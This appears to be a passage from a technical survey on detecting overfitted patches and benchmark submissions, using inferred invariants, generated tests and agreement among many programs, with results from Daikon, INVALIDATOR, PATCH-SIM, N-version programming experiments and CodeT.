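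Another of the classes, a stack of integers, contained a fault that the original tests had missed. Its method for reading the top item returned −1 for an empty stack. The tests never put a negative number on the stack, so Daikon inferred that the method returns −1 exactly when the stack is empty. Jtest then pushed −1 onto an empty stack and read it back, which violated the property. A result of −1 could mean either an empty stack or a stored −1, and even a suite that executed every path through the code could have missed this ambiguity.

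Xie and Notkin found this violation only after they removed the inferred preconditions, which are properties that held at the start of every method call in the tests. One precondition was that the stack never contained a negative number. Negative numbers were permitted, but the tests hadn't used any, and the precondition kept Jtest from trying the input that exposed the violation.

With the preconditions removed, the method flagged 24 new inputs for the four student solutions. Xie and Notkin inspected them and judged that 17 revealed faults. One input sent a solution into an endless loop that used up all available memory. Across all the classes, a median of 68% of flagged inputs revealed faults without the preconditions, compared with 20% with them. For inputs chosen because they reached new branches, the median was 0%.

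The 68% needs a large discount. Pacheco (2005), in *Eclat*, reports, citing Xie, that most of the errors found this way came from illegal inputs, meaning inputs that the program was never required to handle. Pacheco's own tool, also called Eclat, tries to separate these from real faults by considering where the violations occur:

| Property violated at entry? | Property violated at exit? | Eclat's label |
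|---|---|---|
| no | no | normal |
| no | yes | reveals a fault |
| yes | no | normal, but new |
| yes | yes | illegal input |

Eclat's rule is based on the idea that the program is probably at fault when an ordinary-looking input produces an odd output, while the input is probably at fault when both look odd. In the square-root example, the rule labels the table's output of −1 at n = 25 a fault, because 25 lies within the range of the tested inputs. At n = 144, the input violates the spurious property n ≤ 99, and the correct result of 12 violates result ≤ 9. The rule would label the input illegal and avoid a false alarm, but it would also discard the table's −1 for n = 144, which is a real error. The rule works best on new inputs that resemble the tested ones. A tester who knows the permitted range from the task statement could ignore the entry properties that conflict with it.

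Pacheco tested Eclat on several collections of Java code, including 97 student solutions to a polynomial assignment, all of which had passed the course staff's tests. Handwritten formal specifications determined whether each generated input was legal and whether it revealed a fault. Eclat generated an average of 2,862 inputs per solution, of which 1.0% revealed faults. It flagged an average of only 1.5 per solution, and 42% of those revealed faults. Passing the staff's tests clearly didn't guarantee that these programs were correct, and the invariants greatly narrowed the search for their errors. However, Pacheco excluded the worst submissions because finding faults in them was too easy. The results also count inputs, so they don't show what share of the faulty solutions a tester would have identified.

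After Eclat merged inputs that violated the same set of properties, 30% of the flagged inputs across all nine experiments revealed faults, 38% were illegal and 31% showed normal behaviour. Before merging, Eclat labelled 59% of the fault-revealing inputs as faults, but only 12% of the inputs with that label revealed one. A single flagged input is therefore enough reason to inspect a submission, but not to reject it. An earlier report on the tool, Pacheco and Ernst's *Eclat* (2004), adds that the generated inputs exposed an error in the staff's solution to the polynomial assignment.

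Eclat did about as well with lower-quality invariants. When Pacheco gave it only the first tenth of each trace, it flagged 5.6 inputs per run, compared with 5.0 for full traces, and 1.2 of them revealed faults, compared with 1.1. The most useful properties may be those that show up after only a few runs, such as a count never being negative.

Eclat used that property to find an error in another version of the integer stack. Removing an item from an empty stack reduced the item count to −1. The call returned normally, so a test that checked only its visible effects would have passed. The program would have failed later, when something else used the stack. Because Daikon had recorded the count as well as the return values, Eclat flagged the call that caused the error.

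### Watching values inside a running program

*Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) describes DIDUCE, a debugging tool for Java that records values wherever a program reads or writes an object or calls a procedure. It starts with the strictest possible invariants and loosens them as new values appear. It reports each change in checking mode but not in training mode, so a tester can train it on runs that went well and then switch to checking.

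To keep up with large programs, DIDUCE uses much simpler properties than Daikon. For each value, it stores the first observation and notes which binary digits have changed since. If a variable has only ever been 0 or 1, only the last digit has changed. The value 2, which is 10 in binary, would change another digit and trigger a report. DIDUCE ranks reports by its confidence in the old invariant, which is the number of observations divided by the number of values the invariant allows. If only one digit has changed in two million observations, the invariant allows two values and its confidence is one million.

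That is nearly what happened in a simulator of computer memory that Hangal and Lam tested. Each memory slot had a status of 0, 1 or 2. One piece of code searched for a free slot by looking only for status 0, although slots with status 2 were also available. Status 2 was so rare at that point in the code that it first appeared after almost an hour of normal running time. DIDUCE reported it with a drop in confidence of more than one million, and the programmer recognised the mistake immediately. Across the whole simulator, DIDUCE exposed two unnoticed faults and helped find the causes of three others.

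DIDUCE also produced many reports that did not indicate faults. One run of the simulator gave 710 violations. Of the 40 with a confidence drop above 100, only one was an actual error. The programmer found several of the others informative, but a benchmark maintainer with hundreds of submissions to grade would have less patience. DIDUCE also warned of a real fault, that the simulated clock had moved backwards, but the warning came early in the run, among many others, and the researchers overlooked it until somebody found the fault independently.

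In another case, a value that the program ignored revealed the bug. A Java library for secure connections began to fail after a programmer added a proxy server, and two days of debugging had only narrowed the problem to one function. DIDUCE, trained on successful runs, reported that a call for reading data had always returned 74, the number of bytes read, and now returned a different number. The library's author had assumed that the call always delivered everything requested, so the code never checked the result. A test of the library's final output would not have checked this number either.

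DIDUCE would probably detect a Java version of the stored square-root table in the same way. Suppose the program calls a standard method to check whether n is in the table before fetching the answer. This call returns true throughout the benchmark's tests but false on the first fresh input, and DIDUCE would report the change even if the table's fallback value satisfied every property of the final result. DIDUCE does not track local variables, so it could miss a submission that stored its answers in a chain of if-statements. A tool that only listed the lines first executed on fresh inputs would reveal the fallback branch in either version, but it would also list the rarely used branches of correct solutions.

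## Comparing a submission with a reference solution

Before language models wrote patches, researchers in automated program repair built tools that made small edits to a buggy program until it passed its tests. Some of the resulting patches were overfitted, and several groups tried to detect them with Daikon. Their experiments predate today's coding agents, but they are the most direct evidence on whether invariants can detect overfitting. Most of them use Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Like a SWE-bench task, each Defects4J bug comes with the buggy code, the developers' corrected code, and tests that fail on the buggy version and pass on the corrected one.

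In *Exploring the Differences between Plausible and Correct Patches at Fine-Grained Level*, Yang and Yang studied 73 of these bugs, for which six repair tools had produced 96 overfitted patches. They ran Daikon on the buggy code and on each patched version, using the project's own tests, and noted which invariants each patch added or removed. For 92 of the 96 patches, these changes differed from those of a correct patch for the same bug.

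These patches could differ even though they all passed, because a test of a large project checks only a few of the values that the project's methods handle. For example, the bug Chart-3 is in a charting library, in a class that stores a series of dated values along with their minimum and maximum. The failing test creates a series with the values 100, 101 and 102, then copies the first two. The copy's maximum should be 101, but the buggy code carries over 102 from the original.

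The developers' fix clears the old maximum before copying anything. An overfitted patch instead recalculates the maximum after each addition, but only once the copy holds more than one value. This patch passes the test, which copies two values, but a copy of one value would keep the wrong maximum. The test never checks the maximum at the entry of the method that adds a value, but the trace records it there. At that point, Daikon reports "maximum = 102" for both the buggy and overfitted versions. For the corrected version, it reports "maximum is one of {100, 101, NaN}", where NaN means "not a number".

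Correct patches change invariants as well. On tests that failed before the repair, 72 of the 73 correct patches changed invariants, as a repair should. On tests that already passed, 59% of the correct patches and about 63% of the overfitted ones did, so a change there tells a tester very little about whether a patch is correct. On average, a patch altered the invariants at 70% to 80% of the program points that the selected tests reached, even though it might have edited only one method.

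The figure of 92 out of 96 is an upper limit on what such a comparison could catch. Yang and Yang did not measure how often two correct patches for the same bug differ, so their result gives no false-alarm rate.

### Flagging any difference

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*, turned the finding into a rule that flags a patch if its invariants differ in any way from those of the reference solution. They tested the rule on patches from 21 repair tools. Daikon produced no results for the Closure project, which left 661 patches.

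The rule flagged 337 of the 457 overfitted patches, a recall of 74%. It also flagged 38 of the 204 correct patches, so its precision, the share of flagged patches that were overfitted, was 90%.

Most of the false alarms had a trivial cause. Daikon identifies each exit point of a method by its line number, and 30 of the 38 false alarms came from correct patches that exited from different lines than the reference solution. In the bug Math-89, for example, a method should reject objects it cannot put in order. The developers' version handles acceptable objects first and throws an exception in the "else" branch. A repair tool's version checks for unacceptable objects first and throws the same type of exception two lines earlier. Of the other eight false alarms, seven came from patches that used different program elements to do the same thing, and one came from a program that read the computer's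 clock, so its invariants changed from run to run.

A tester could avoid the line-number problem by matching exit points in some other way. If that removed all 30 of these false alarms, the rate would fall from 19% to 4%. But overfitted patches move lines too, so some of the 337 catches may be due only to a changed line number. Wang and colleagues looked for this cause only among the false alarms, so the recall of a corrected rule is unknown.

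### INVALIDATOR's two rules

A narrower comparison comes from Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Invalidator*. Their tool, INVALIDATOR, runs Daikon on the buggy version, the reference solution and the patch. It keeps two groups of tests apart: those that passed on the buggy version and those that failed on it. Write pass(V) for the invariants that version V yields on the formerly passing tests, and fail(V) for those it yields on the formerly failing tests. INVALIDATOR then builds two sets:

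C = pass(buggy) ∩ pass(reference)

E = fail(buggy) \ fail(reference)

C contains the invariants that the buggy version and the reference solution share. The developers' fix did not change these properties, so they approximate correct behaviour. E contains the invariants that the buggy version yields but the reference solution does not, which approximate the error. INVALIDATOR flags a patch if any member of C is missing from pass(patch) or any member of E is present in fail(patch).

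The buggy version filters out irrelevant differences. Developers often add code unrelated to the bug, and the simple rule would flag a correct patch for lacking that code's invariants. The buggy version also lacks these invariants, so they are never included in C.

This filter may miss incorrect patches, such as the one from the earlier calendar export example that skips appointments on 29 February. That patch breaks the invariant that the number of appointments written equals the number in the calendar, but only on the formerly failing test, because no test that exported such an appointment could have passed before. INVALIDATOR looks for members of C only on the formerly passing tests, where the patch still writes every appointment. On the failing test, the buggy version crashes before the export method exits, so Daikon has no exit values to infer an error from. Both rules would probably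 miss this patch, while the simple difference rule would catch it.

To compare two invariants, INVALIDATOR first checks whether their text is identical. If not, it passes both to Z3, a program that decides logical formulas, and treats them as the same if each implies the other, so it recognises a ≥ b and b ≤ a as the same property. A one-way implication does not count as a match, which affects one of the paper's own examples.

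The example is Math-84, an endless loop in a mathematics library. A method should repeat a search step until the results converge, but it never checks whether they have. The developers added the check. The repair tool Kali instead inserted an unconditional return, so the method always stops after one step. The formerly failing test passes because the program no longer hangs, but the search now stops too early.

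On the buggy and reference versions, Daikon reports that the iteration counter is higher after the call than before it: iterations > orig(iterations). On Kali's version it reports that the counter rises by exactly 1. Le-Cong and colleagues describe the shared invariant as violated, but the patch actually satisfies it:

iterations = orig(iterations) + 1 implies iterations > orig(iterations).

Daikon leaves the weaker property off the patch's list because a stronger one implies it, and Z3 finds no match because the weaker property doesn't imply the stronger one. The flag is therefore based on the weaker property's absence from the list, even though no run of the patched program falsified it.

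Kali's patch was rightly flagged, but a correct patch could be flagged for the same reason. If somebody repaired the loop and also improved the search so that it settled after one step in every test, Daikon would again report a rise of exactly 1. Checking the patch's new invariant against the reference solution's trace gives better evidence. Any call in which the reference solution takes several steps falsifies "rises by exactly 1", so the two programs must have behaved differently on the same test. Le-Cong and colleagues use the new invariant this way when they introduce the example, but neither of their rules covers an invariant that the buggy version lacks. Counting only falsified members of C would flag fewer correct patches but would miss Kali's. The published results do not show how many other incorrect patches are caught only because an invariant is absent.

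In Math-58, a method fits a bell curve to data points. It sometimes tries an invalid negative standard deviation, and the curve function throws an exception that stops the fit. The developers rerouted the call through another method, which wraps the function in code that catches the exception. The repair tool Nopol instead added a condition so that the function throws the exception only when the standard deviation is exactly zero. The test then passes, but the function accepts negative values.

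At the entry of the method that does the fitting, the buggy version and Nopol's version both yield the invariant that the function belongs to the ordinary curve class. In the reference solution, it belongs to the wrapper class. INVALIDATOR therefore flags Nopol's patch under the rule about error invariants. According to Le-Cong and colleagues, a method based on generated tests missed the patch. Yet the invariant reflects how the developers chose to fix the bug and is unrelated to negative standard deviations. If a correct patch caught the exception inside the fitting method, that method would still receive a function of the ordinary class, and INVALIDATOR would flag the patch too.

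If neither rule flags a patch, INVALIDATOR uses a classifier that analyzes the code without running it. CodeBERT, a language model trained on source code, converts the buggy, reference and patched code each into a list of 768 numbers. The classifier uses the patch's distance from the other two to estimate the probability that the patch is overfitted. INVALIDATOR flags the patch if that probability exceeds 0.975.

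A SWE-bench task supplies everything the two rules need except a Daikon front end for Python. A task that provides only a function stub has no buggy version, so a tester could not build C or E and would have to use the simple difference rule instead.

### Results on 139 patches

INVALIDATOR's abstract mentions 885 patches, but Le-Cong and colleagues used most of these to train and tune the text classifier. They evaluated the tool on 139 others, of which 109 were overfitted and 30 correct.

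| Method | Caught (of 109) | False alarms (of 30) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference rule | 59 | 7 | 54% | 89% |
| INVALIDATOR, invariant rules only | 56 | 2 | 51% | 97% |
| INVALIDATOR, text classifier only | 74 | 3 | 68% | 96% |
| INVALIDATOR, complete | 86 | 3 | 79% | 97% |

The text classifier did better alone than the invariant rules did, so the main result of 79% reflects analysis of the code's text more than analysis of its behavior at runtime. Still, the invariant rules caught 12 patches that the classifier missed, without adding any false alarms.

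The invariant rules caught slightly fewer overfitted patches than the simple difference rule, but they raised two false alarms instead of seven. With only 30 correct patches, there are too few to be sure that this apparent improvement is real. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 1% to 22% for the invariant rules and 10% to 42% for the difference rule.

Of the 56 patches that the invariant rules caught, 42 had kept an error invariant and 24 lacked a shared one, and some did both. Recall fell from 51% to 35% when Le-Cong and colleagues ran Daikon only on the methods that the developers had changed. This fits Yang and Yang's observation that a patch affects invariants far from the edited code. Covering those distant invariants makes the check slow, because Daikon has to process every method that the tests run. Le-Cong and colleagues allowed five hours of inference per patch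 and left any unfinished cases to the text classifier.

### Comparing outputs and execution paths

A much simpler check is also to run the reference solution and the submission on the same new inputs and compare their behaviour. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) tested this method, which they call random testing with ground truth (RGT), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*. Two programs, EvoSuite and Randoop, generate inputs and record the reference solution's behaviour as the expected result. RGT flags any patch that returns a different value, throws a different exception or runs out of time on any of these inputs.

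On 638 Defects4J patches, RGT flagged 274 (72%) of the 381 that earlier researchers had labelled overfitted and 16 of the 257 they had labelled correct. Ye and colleagues examined these 16 and found that ten were overfitted, leaving six false alarms. Some of the six came from inputs the program was never meant to handle, and three came from optimisations or flaws in the developers' fix.

RGT could correct human judgements because each flag comes with an input and two conflicting results, so a person can decide which result is right. An invariant missing from a list gives the reviewer no such example. The episode also raises doubts about the labels in all of these studies. Wu and colleagues recount an experiment in which professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch, and were unanimous on only 118.

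Wang and colleagues compared invariants with generated tests on the same set of patches. EvoSuite's tests alone caught 54% of the overfitted patches, while the simple difference rule for invariants caught 74%. However, only the EvoSuite figure includes Closure, where EvoSuite did badly and Daikon produced nothing. Without Closure, EvoSuite caught about 310 of 459, or 68%, based on their results for individual projects. The invariants still caught slightly more, but raised 38 false alarms compared with EvoSuite's three.

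All three of EvoSuite's false alarms concerned one bug, Lang-7. The developers had added a check for bad input to an inner function, and three repair tools had put the same check in the only function that calls the inner one. EvoSuite called the inner function directly and found a difference that no user could encounter. Invariants inferred from a project's own tests avoid this problem because those tests use the program as its developers intended, but such invariants also give no information about situations that the tests never create.

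Le-Cong and colleagues also list results for RGT on their 139 patches, with 70 caught and five false alarms. RGT's counts are all identical to those for another method in the same table, which may be a copying error, so it is safer to rely on the larger studies.

PATCH-SIM, a tool described in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), works without a reference solution. It assumes that a correct repair barely changes how the program runs on passing tests but clearly changes how it runs on failing ones. The tool generates new inputs and classes each as passing or failing, according to which of the original tests it resembles in the statements it executes. It then measures how much the patch changes the path taken on each input. In the original evaluation, on nearly the same 139 patches, PATCH-SIM rejected 56% of the overfitted patches, slightly more than INVALIDATOR's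 invariant rules did, and none of the correct ones.

### Small, self-contained programs

QuixBugs is a closer match for many benchmark tasks than Defects4J, whose projects are large. It consists of 40 short programs, each with a bug in a single line, that implement classic algorithms such as sorting a list or searching a graph. Ye, Martinez and colleagues ran five repair tools on the Java versions in *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (2018). Their expanded 2021 journal article covers 338 patches that passed the tests, 53.3% of which were overfitted, and adds an invariant check against the reference solution.

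The three automatic methods in that article differed greatly in accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EvoSuite tests generated from the reference solution | 98.2% |
| Inputs sampled evenly from each program's permitted range | 80.8% |
| Invariants inferred from the reference solution | 58.3% |

If accuracy here means the share of all verdicts that were correct, the invariant check was hardly better than flagging every patch, which would have scored 53.3%.

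Le-Cong and colleagues blame the poor results of such checks on false alarms, since any invariant specific to the developers' version counts against a correct patch. Recursion might make false alarms more common in small programs. Two correct sorting functions can divide a list differently and call themselves with different arguments, which gives them different invariants at the entry point. The checks also have little benefit for small programs, which have few internal methods whose values the tests leave unchecked. Such values exposed the overfitted patch in Chart-3.

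For a single function with one right answer per input, comparing invariants at the function's boundary cannot reveal an error that comparing the results directly would miss. If a submission returns the same results as the reference solution on a set of fresh inputs, their boundary invariants match too. Comparing invariants can also miss many errors that a direct comparison would reveal, as with the square-root tables.

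Invariants are more useful when the task permits several right answers. If a task accepts any shortest route between two towns, for example, a direct comparison with the reference would flag a correct submission that chose a different route. If the tester records the route's length and the shortest distance as variables, the invariant that they are equal would hold for both routes and fail for a longer one.

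### Correct solutions that look wrong

Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their text from the developers' version, and some changed a different part of the program. Every check against a reference solution has to allow for such differences. Comparing outputs allows any internal difference that doesn't change the results, but comparing invariants inside the program can reject a correct patch because of one.

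For Chart-3, three repair tools produced the same alternative to the reference solution, a patch that recalculates the maximum at the start of every addition. The team behind one tool had labelled it correct, another team had labelled it overfitted, and a third was undecided. Ye and his co-authors discussed it with the second and third teams, who eventually agreed that it was correct.

When the first addition to the copy begins, this correct patch still has the old maximum of 102 because the recalculation hasn't run yet, whereas the reference solution has already cleared it. The simple difference rule would therefore probably flag the correct patch at the same program point as the overfitted one. By the start of the second addition, the correct patch has replaced 102 with 100, but the overfitted patch has not. INVALIDATOR's rule about error invariants could tell the two apart, since "maximum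 = 102" doesn't hold at every addition for the correct patch. This is a good reason to use the buggy version as well as the reference solution. It doesn't always help, though. In Math-58, the error invariant describes the route the developers chose rather than the fault.

The risk is probably greater for model-written solutions to stub tasks, which may share no internal program points with the reference solution, than for patches from repair tools, which usually change only a line or two.

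### A different mix of submissions

A check that works on one collection of patches may fail on another. Yang, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Attention* (2022) with PraPR, a repair tool that tries every edit it can make instead of stopping at the first patch that passes. PraPR produced 1,988 passing patches for Defects4J bugs, of which only 83 were correct.

Several methods assume that correct patches resemble the original code more closely than overfitted ones do. That was true of the earlier collections, but not of PraPR's patches, where many overfitted edits are tiny. Text comparison can also give very different scores to equivalent patches. One patch disabled a block of code by changing its condition to "false", which has the same effect as deleting the block. A standard measure of similarity to the original code gave 0.83 for the changed condition and 0.34 for the deletion. The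 two versions run identically, so they should yield the same invariants, apart from any difference in line numbers.

Yang, Wang and colleagues left out every method that needs a reference solution, so how well INVALIDATOR would do on PraPR's patches is unknown. INVALIDATOR's text classifier compares a patch with both the buggy and the reference code, which may make it more robust than classifiers that see only the buggy code. But it was also trained on the older collections, and much of the tool's recall comes from this classifier.

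PATCH-SIM's results varied considerably between evaluations. The table combines the original evaluation with the two later ones. Developers' patches are all correct, so any that PATCH-SIM flags as incorrect are false alarms.

| Patches | Overfitted, caught | Correct, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, repair tools | 62 of 110 | 0 of 29 |
| Original evaluation, developers | none included | 16 of 194 (8%) |
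| Wang and colleagues, repair tools | 249 of 641 | 51 of 237 (22%) |
| PraPR study, repair tool | 210 of 493 | 3 of 10 |
| PraPR study, developers | none included | 65 of 175 (37%) |

PATCH-SIM did not keep its perfect score on correct patches in later evaluations. Wang and colleagues checked 24 correct patches that also appear in the original evaluation and got the same verdict on all but one, so the tool had not changed much. The new patches were harder. In one false alarm from the PraPR study, a correct patch changed "≥ 0" to "> 0" in a condition that triggers an exception. Some passing tests that had triggered the exception no longer did, so their execution paths changed a lot and PATCH-SIM rejected the patch.

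Even if a method's error rates stay the same, its precision depends on how many of the submissions are wrong. Let w be the share of wrong submissions, r the recall and f the share of correct submissions that the method flags. Then

precision = wr / (wr + (1 − w)f).

In INVALIDATOR's evaluation, 78% of the patches were overfitted, so there were few correct ones to flag by mistake. If instead 34.4% of passing submissions were wrong, a figure whose source is given later, 1,000 passing submissions would include 344 wrong ones and 656 correct ones. At the rates measured on the 139 patches, the simple difference rule would flag 186 of the wrong submissions and 153 of the correct ones, for a precision of about 55%. INVALIDATOR would flag 271 of the wrong submissions and 66 of the correct ones, for a precision of 81%.

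| Share of submissions that are wrong | Simple difference rule | INVALIDATOR, invariant rules only | INVALIDATOR, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (the evaluation set) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 34.4% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

If only 10% of submissions were wrong, more than half of the submissions INVALIDATOR flagged would be correct, so a benchmark maintainer would have to check each one before rejecting it. These figures are also rough because they rest on only 30 correct patches. INVALIDATOR's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, which would put its precision between 0.95 and 0.61 if 34.4% of submissions were wrong.

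### Trials on model-written code

All of these calculations use error rates from older repair tools, because direct measurements on language models' solutions seem to be missing. Wu and colleagues' November 2026 audit covers patch checking from the early repair tools to current coding agents, and its part on coding agents reports no study that infers invariants from submissions. The audit selected its sources by targeted searches and did not aim to be exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

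The closest evidence is a small result in Wang and colleagues' experiment. One of their 21 repair tools, SequenceR, is a neural network that writes the replacement code itself. The simple difference rule caught between 75% and 80% of the overfitted patches from the other kinds of tool, but only 4.17% of SequenceR's, or one patch in 24. EvoSuite's tests caught 34% of SequenceR's overfitted patches, though that figure includes Closure. Wang and colleagues explain that SequenceR's patches mostly altered variables that were not return values, so the inferred invariants rarely captured the change.

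## Comparing many submissions with one another

Some tasks have no reference solution, and a reference solution can be wrong, as Pacheco and Ernst found with the course staff's answer to the polynomial assignment. But a popular benchmark soon collects many submissions for the same task. A tester could infer properties from all of them, keep the ones that most submissions satisfy (consensus invariants), and flag any submission that violates one. The majority replaces the reference solution, so the method depends on the same mistake rarely appearing in many submissions.

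### Finding what most submissions share

Suppose a task supplies some coin values and an amount, and asks for the fewest coins that add up to the amount. The values always include 1, so every amount is possible. The coins may come in any order, and if several combinations tie, any of them is correct. The benchmark's tests use only coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, and nine submissions pass. The tester could then proceed as follows:

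1. Write a wrapper that calls every submission in the same way and records the coin values, the amount, the returned list, and the list's length and sum.
2. Generate fresh inputs, including unfamiliar coin values, and run all nine submissions on the same ones.
3. Run Daikon on each trace separately, with the same settings, and pool the reported invariants into one list.
4. Check every property on that list against all nine traces, because a property can be absent from Daikon's output for a submission that satisfies it.
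5. Keep the properties that most of the traces satisfy, and flag each submission whose trace falsifies one, along with the input responsible.

A submission that stores the tested answers and otherwise returns an empty list would violate the property "the sum of the returned list equals the amount". If the other eight submissions satisfy that property, comparing them with this one reveals the fault. The survival formula still gives the number of fresh inputs needed to reveal a rarer fault.

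Running all submissions on the same inputs also removes one source of false alarms. If each input has only one right answer, all correct submissions share the same boundary invariants, including spurious ones. A violation then means that the flagged submission and the majority gave different answers for some input, so one of them must be wrong. This doesn't hold for the coin task, where the coins can be returned in any order. If eight submissions return the largest coin first and the ninth returns the smallest first, "the returned list is in descending order" becomes a consensus invariant, and the tester flags the ninth submission even though it is correct.

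The wrapper records values only at the outer interface, because programs written from scratch may share no other program points. For example, one submission might build a table of the best answers for all smaller amounts while another calls itself recursively, and there is no obvious way to match their internal invariants.

Joshy and Le (*Invariant Diffs*, 2019) matched program points automatically by combining several versions of a program into one graph of possible execution paths. Their tool analyses the code without running it, and compares properties only at points where the versions' source code is the same. In experiments on 104 versions of small programs for maths problems, they found that the shared properties could express meaningful specifications even when different people had written the versions. They proposed using these properties to explain code changes and generate assertions,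 which is less demanding than deciding which program is wrong.

### How often the majority is wrong

Suppose each of nine submissions has a probability of 0.3 of getting some behaviour wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least five are wrong is

Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.099,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k submissions from nine. The majority is therefore wrong about 10% of the time. If the errors coincide completely, the nine submissions are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is wrong 30% of the time, just like a single submission. Collecting 25 submissions would reduce the independent figure to 1.7% but leave the other at 30%.

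Errors can also partly coincide, because some requirements are harder than others. If a quarter of the behaviours are hard enough that each submission gets each one wrong with probability 0.9, and each submission gets any other behaviour wrong with probability 0.1, the average error rate is still 0.3.

| How the errors arise | Majority wrong | Lone dissenter is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, always with probability 0.3 | 9.9% | 0.3% of cases |
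| With traps in a quarter of the behaviours | 25% | 25% of cases |
| All submissions err together | 30% | no lone dissenters |

Suppose eight submissions agree and one differs. If errors are independent, the one that differs is about 377 times as likely to be wrong as right. With the traps, it is the only correct program in one case out of four. A tester who knows only the average error rate cannot tell which of these situations applies.

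### Independently written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same critical program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write a missile-defence program from the same requirements, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. A separate, heavily tested version supplied the right answers.

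The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the reported test statistic implies that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not blame the requirements for these faults. The common faults they analysed involved programs from both universities, so a shared university did not explain them either.

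About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson considered one possible explanation, that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. This would make consensus invariants less reliable, because every submission being compared has already passed the benchmark's tests.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. A recent replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, is more informative about model-written code. They gave the original requirements to agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Over the next million tests, two or more programs failed together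 on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages also failed together. In 146 cross-language pairs, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes gave the wrong answer.

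Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. Across every possible group of three programs, a majority vote averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. But voting mostly removed failures unique to one program. The published totals are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the 17,296 groups would contain at least two of the 18 and so fail on those inputs, for an average of 130.96 failures per group, close to the reported 130.99.

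If that reconstruction is right, comparing all 48 programs would expose the fault, because the 18 programs in the faulty cluster are a minority. In about 19% of random samples of nine programs, though, at least five would come from that cluster, and the tester would flag the correct programs instead.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured shared failures on 224 contest problems, using 12 models and five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the remaining programs in pairs. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they would share 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure on average by chance. For a typical problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures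 than expected by chance. The figure was 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

This calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the overlap may reflect a few difficult tests. The overlap is still a problem for a tester who relies on the majority, because the majority is wrong whenever most programs fail the same test, whatever the reason.

The source of the submissions matters, though. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the prompt made little difference. Nine submissions from nine models are therefore better evidence than nine attempts by one model, but much weaker evidence than nine programs that fail independently. No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS.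 The exact rates may not apply to today's leading models, because the models in this experiment were smaller or older, and the stronger ones among them had more distinctive failures.

Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same tests. For a problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of these programs had the same underlying flaw, which was to rely on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of working out how the values were arranged. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note in *TestJack* that submissions for one benchmark task often fail for the same reasons.

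### Selecting programs whose outputs agree

The nearest tested practice is to generate many programs for a task and select one by agreement. In *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the same model writes both the programs and a large set of tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, then chooses a program from the group with the highest score.

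For a task that asks whether every number in a list is below a limit, 61 correct programs passed 218 generated tests, for a score of 13,298 (61 × 218). Another 30 programs mishandled the boundary but passed 226 tests, because some of the generated tests were wrong too. Their score was 6,780 (30 × 226), so the larger group ranked higher despite passing fewer tests.

On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, a program picked at random from the output of a 2022 OpenAI model was correct 47.0% of the time. CodeT raised this to 65.8%. Grouping the programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group, ignoring the test results, gave 55.1%. On much harder contest problems, CodeT raised the rate only from 0.7% to 2.1%. Choosing by agreement can't find a correct program if the model hasn't written one, and is unlikely to if correct programs are very rare.

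CodeT assumes that two incorrect programs will rarely agree by chance, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold. With a weaker model, they found 53 HumanEval tasks for which the model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked a different group of programs first. One ambiguously worded task asked for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values was odd, and in descending order if it was even. Four programs used the sum of the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three programs with the right interpretation passed 158. Multiplying programs by tests gave scores of 552 and 474, so CodeT ranked the programs with the wrong interpretation higher.

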